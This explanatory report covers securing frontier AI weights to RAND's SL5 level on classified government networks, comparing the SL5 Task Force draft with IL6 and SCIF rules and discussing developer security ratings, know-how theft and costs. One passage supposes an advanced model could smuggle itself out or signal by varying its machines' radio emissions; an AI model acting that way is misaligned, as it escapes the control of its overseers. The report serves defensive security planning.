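RAND also designed the levels to measure only protection against theft of the weights, leaving tampering and outages out of scope. A network could meet every SL5 requirement on RAND's list and still leak the reports its analysts read.

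### The draft standard for SL5

RAND described what an SL5 system should achieve, but a company needs detailed specifications to build one. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to write them. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026, with help from OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

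The draft assumes an OC5 operation backed by a state's infrastructure and by access the state has built up over decades. It is meant mainly for an AI developer close to automating its own research. At that stage, the developer would gain more from using the model internally than from selling access to it, so it could more easily cut the model off from the internet. A defence agency is already in that position because it has no public customers.

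The whole network would be air-gapped, although it could join several sites through encrypted links. It would contain one or more weight enclaves. Each enclave would occupy a single building and contain only the machines that need direct access to the weights, for example to train, run or study the model. No program could run there until staff had tested, approved and signed it, so engineers couldn't write and test code there. Experiments, including any that an AI model designs, would run in confined environments elsewhere on the network.

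If an agency adopted this design on SIPRNet, the analyst who tracks fuel deliveries would notice little difference. Her terminal and the application that retrieves her forty reports would stay outside the enclave. The prompt would go in, and the answer would come out through a connection with a hardware limit on its speed. An administrator of the application would have no way to reach the weights.

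The buildings would follow a subset of ICD 705, the rules for SCIFs. The subset depends on whether the company fears only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research. Rooms would have interlocking doors and motion sensors, and no windows unless a safety code required them. Guards would have to respond to an alarm within 15 minutes, or within five if protected material was outside locked containers.

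Inside those rooms, the racks that process weights would have their own shielding, strong enough to cut the power of radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion. The rooms are already shielded, but Thiergart and colleagues want a second layer in case the first fails. They also suggest that an advanced model might be able to send messages by varying the radio emissions of the machines it runs on. They treat a model that tries to smuggle itself out as a kind of insider, but leave specific measures against it for a later version.

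### How an accredited classified cloud compares

IL6 and the SCIF rules already cover much of this. The table compares a typical accredited system with the draft, using published requirements from DISA, NIST and the intelligence agencies. Details vary between sites, and less is public about systems above Secret.

| Area | Accredited classified cloud | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Separate from the internet | Also separates the weights from the rest of the network |
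| Outgoing data | Filters and one-way devices | Adds a hardware cap on speed |
| Software | Only listed programs may run | Adds signatures for all code on the AI chips, and bans interactive coding near the weights |
| Building | An approved secure room for Secret data, or a SCIF for compartmented intelligence | SCIF-style construction at every site, plus shielded racks |
| AI chips | Commercial products with whatever protection they offer | Chips that can keep weights from their own server |
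| Two-person control | Where the owner or another rule requires it | Required in the protected rooms and for work on the weights |
| Vetting | Government investigation and continuous checks | A private imitation, with fewer records to search |
| Links between sites | Can use encryptors that the NSA certifies for classified traffic | Two commercial encryptors in series, in alarmed conduit |
| Who approves the site | A government official | The company's own security chief or site manager |

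The draft calls for more than the government does in the first six rows. The government has stronger vetting and independent approval, and access to better encryptors. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge these differences and list as an open question whether a company's certification of its own building provides meaningful assurance.

The rules differ because they protect different things. Rules for classified information mainly control who may see it, so they treat a terabyte of weights like any other file on the approved system. The draft treats weights differently because a thief would need nearly the whole file. An agency could combine the two approaches by adding a weight enclave to an accredited network, but it would have to wait for the necessary chips.

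Nobody can yet use the draft as a checklist for bringing an IL6 system up to SL5. The complete standard is meant to build on IL6, but version 0.1 left the detailed mapping between them to "future revisions". The draft includes individual additions, such as shielded racks, but an agency can't conclude that an IL6 system with those additions has reached SL5.

### The weakest copy

The weights on a classified network usually also exist on the developer's own systems, and often on those of the cloud companies that serve its customers. A thief needs only one copy, and can avoid the best defences by stealing a less secure one. That makes "Additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" one of the easiest of the 38 attack vectors to exploit.

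Suppose a foreign service has a 5% chance of stealing the classified copy over some period and a 30% chance of stealing the developer's copy. If the two risks are independent, the service has about a 34% chance of getting at least one copy. Cutting the risk to the classified copy from 5% to 1% would reduce the combined risk only to about 31%. Halving the risk to the developer's copy would reduce it to about 19%. The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds whenever one copy is much easier to steal than the other.

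RAND advised developers in 2024 to keep all copies of a model on a few monitored systems and to give fewer people access. It found that few companies did this, though it thought they could within a year. Supplying a government works against that advice, because each new network adds a copy and another group of administrators. The copy on the classified network might even be less secure than the developer's own, if the developer's security is excellent and the agency's site is small and short of staff. The latest evidence suggests that this is uncommon.

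### The SL3 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or slightly below. Its sources were two people familiar with the matter, according to the Greek news site Protothema. Reuters couldn't independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Press coverage of the report doesn't identify the assessors or explain how they tested the companies.

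Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

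Anthropic replied that defending against advanced state-backed attackers needed more investment and was a national security matter for government and industry to address together. A spokesperson said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of its development computers, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in its reported reply.

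The best evidence for the rating comes from Anthropic. According to Free Press Journal, the company acknowledged in an August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques, and added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, although saying that other developers also fall short makes Anthropic's position look normal.

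A developer's copy protected at SL3 should be safe from most criminals but not from a determined state service. An SL5 enclave on SIPRNet would therefore do little to keep a commercial model out of foreign hands. ynet points out that the report contained no evidence of a theft.

### When the government holds the only copy

The classified copy matters more when nobody else has the same weights. This happens when an agency fine-tunes a model on secret documents, or when a developer trains a military version inside an accredited data centre, as the Pentagon has considered. It can also happen when a developer deletes an old version that an agency still uses. The public can't buy a custom model such as Claude Gov, but the classified copy is not necessarily the only one, since the developer built the model and may have kept a copy.

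Models whose weights anyone can download are at the other extreme, and RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of them against theft. NVIDIA, one of the companies with a Pentagon agreement, publishes the weights of some of its models. An agency that used such a model could concentrate on protecting its documents and making sure nobody had altered the model.

An agency would therefore benefit from recording where else each model exists before it pays for extra protection. Weights that exist nowhere else should go into the enclave first, and they may need a different version of it. The draft's cap on outgoing data assumes a very large file, and Thiergart and colleagues say that other controls are necessary when that assumption fails. It may fail for fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning often produces a small file of changes, and a thief needs only that file if the base model is public or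 already stolen.

For an agency that cares most about its documents, labels, access checks and close monitoring of administrators probably come before shielded racks.

### Know-how outside any enclave

A state could also learn how to build a similar model. In a July 2026 RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. They propose five security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five categories of attacker.

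A company can lock the weights file in one place, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, messages, failed experiments and the memories of staff. A few lines of code or a glance at a screen can give away a technique, so a cap on outgoing data is almost useless for protecting know-how.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, which means giving researchers access only to the information they need for their work. The first two levels mostly extend what well-run companies already do. ISL3 adds formal classification, separate network zones and controls on insiders. ISL4 and ISL5 may require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. These conditions are close to those of a secret weapons programme, and researchers who expect to talk freely with colleagues may not accept them.

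Stolen weights are still more convenient than stolen techniques. In 2024, RAND cited estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A state that stole only the techniques would still need the chips, the data and months of training. But it could build on the techniques for years, whereas a stolen model soon falls behind. *After Mythos*, a set of proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts China's AI industry seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If that's right, a stolen model might save a Chinese developer less than a year, while stolen techniques could help it catch up for good.

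The classified data centre's security does not cover any of this know-how. The people who understand the techniques best work at the developer, mostly without clearances, so a rival can acquire an equivalent model even if an agency protects its own network perfectly.

### A national effort to reach SL5

Because the developer is now the easier target for anyone who wants the weights, most proposals would have the government help protect the developer too. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the U.S. government must treat the security of leading AI companies as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision.

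Nevo gives two reasons not to leave security to the companies. First, a company suffers only part of the harm if someone steals or corrupts its model. For example, a backdoor that a foreign service plants for use in wartime doesn't reduce the company's peacetime profits. Second, a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't. Nevo's example of the result is version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework, which planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

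Nevo proposes a "sprint" of two to three years, led by the White House, covering chips, software, staff, buildings and security operations. The Defense or Energy Department would first build small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones. These sites could host sensitive government work and any model found after training to need urgent protection. Full-scale data centres would follow, owned by the government and run with private partners, like the Energy Department's national laboratories. Teams from the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack the systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, break-ins and borrowed staff accounts.

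IAPS also recommends a small pilot for running models securely, to find out how well advanced measures work and what they cost. This looks like its most useful recommendation for classified networks, because running a finished model avoids the hardest conflicts in the SL5 draft, such as training across several sites. An agency could try a pilot on a single model it had fine-tuned itself.

### Government vetting and intelligence for developers

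A quicker remedy is to give developers help they can't buy, such as checking job applicants against intelligence files and warning developers which foreign service is targeting them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the government should share intelligence and security expertise with AI companies. OpenAI says the government has classified intelligence and secure computing that no company can replicate. That's true, though a company also benefits if taxpayers cover part of its security costs. IAPS wants the NSA to extend its industry partnerships to AI developers and their data centres, so that it can help detect attacks on those that volunteer.

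The government has started to move in this direction. In June 2026 the White House told national security agencies to form closer partnerships with AI companies and to guard advanced models and data centres against foreign adversaries, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, from the same month, lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one form of help, according to Just Security. But the help is only for willing companies, so a developer that finds the conditions too slow or intrusive can decline it.

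Government vetting could also be used to exclude foreigners. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that officials had suggested barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models, and that industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order that June. Vetting only the few people who can copy the weights would avoid this, but it would do little to protect know-how, which most researchers have.

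### What SL5 would cost

Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. Developers may worry more about losing speed. Rosen, now research director at IAPS, says that isolation would slow down adjusting and improving models and have real economic costs, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. Anthropic's six-week delay gives some idea of the scale of the slowdown, and the company was still far below SL5 afterwards.

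RAND also warns, in a separate study of seven security compliance systems from industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, that overly strict rules could hold back innovation, shut out small firms and make American companies less competitive. Only a handful of developers could afford an SL5 site, so requiring every developer to have one would also protect the largest from competition.

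Arnold (2025) argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that the same slowness is a reason to start immediately, because secure data centres and supply chains take years to build while models improve in months. Nevo answers the cost objection by proposing to develop the tools and decide later how widely to use them. That avoids slowing research today, but much of the money must still be spent up front, because the chips and buildings have to exist before anyone can switch the protection on.

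SL5 security looks much easier to justify for a government site that only runs models, because the site already has guards, cleared staff and an isolated network, and slow access for researchers hardly matters. Developers would probably gain more from moving steadily beyond SL3 than from waiting for a complete SL5 data centre, since each improvement makes an attack harder.

### Who would control a protected model?

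Tighter security also gives more power to whoever runs it. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that the risks are real and expects governments to take more control of advanced AI. But he warns that trusting governments blindly could leave the technology in the hands of intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He wants security measures that also spread some of that power.

This objection is strongest for government-owned data centres. Security measures that keep out foreign spies also keep out journalists and most outside researchers, and a developer may no longer be able to see how officials use its model, as has already happened to Anthropic on classified networks. One safeguard would be to give cleared inspectors from outside the operating agency the right to examine the logs. Another would be to leave several competing companies in charge of developing models, with the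 government supplying only vetting, warnings and test attacks. Both would give more people access, which adds some security risk.

### Can anyone reach SL5?

According to Nevo, no existing facility or plan allows full use of the most advanced models while also defending them against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. The difficulty is in doing both, since a model stored on a disk in a guarded vault is fairly safe but can't be used.

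Thiergart and colleagues are cautious about their own design, saying only that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" such an operation. They don't know whether suitable chips will arrive in time, and they have the same doubts about poisoned data, long-distance links and private vetting. A government site has its own vetting and better encryptors, but it buys the same chips and receives models trained on the same public data.

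Even a finished site would be hard to test. The quarterly test attacks that Nevo proposes would find many weaknesses, and American agencies have the skills to make them realistic. But an exercise lasting a few weeks can't reproduce an operation in which a foreign service spends years placing an employee at a supplier, or threatens an administrator's family. The site's owners might learn that it had withstood several serious attacks, but they couldn't tell whether an undetected one had succeeded.
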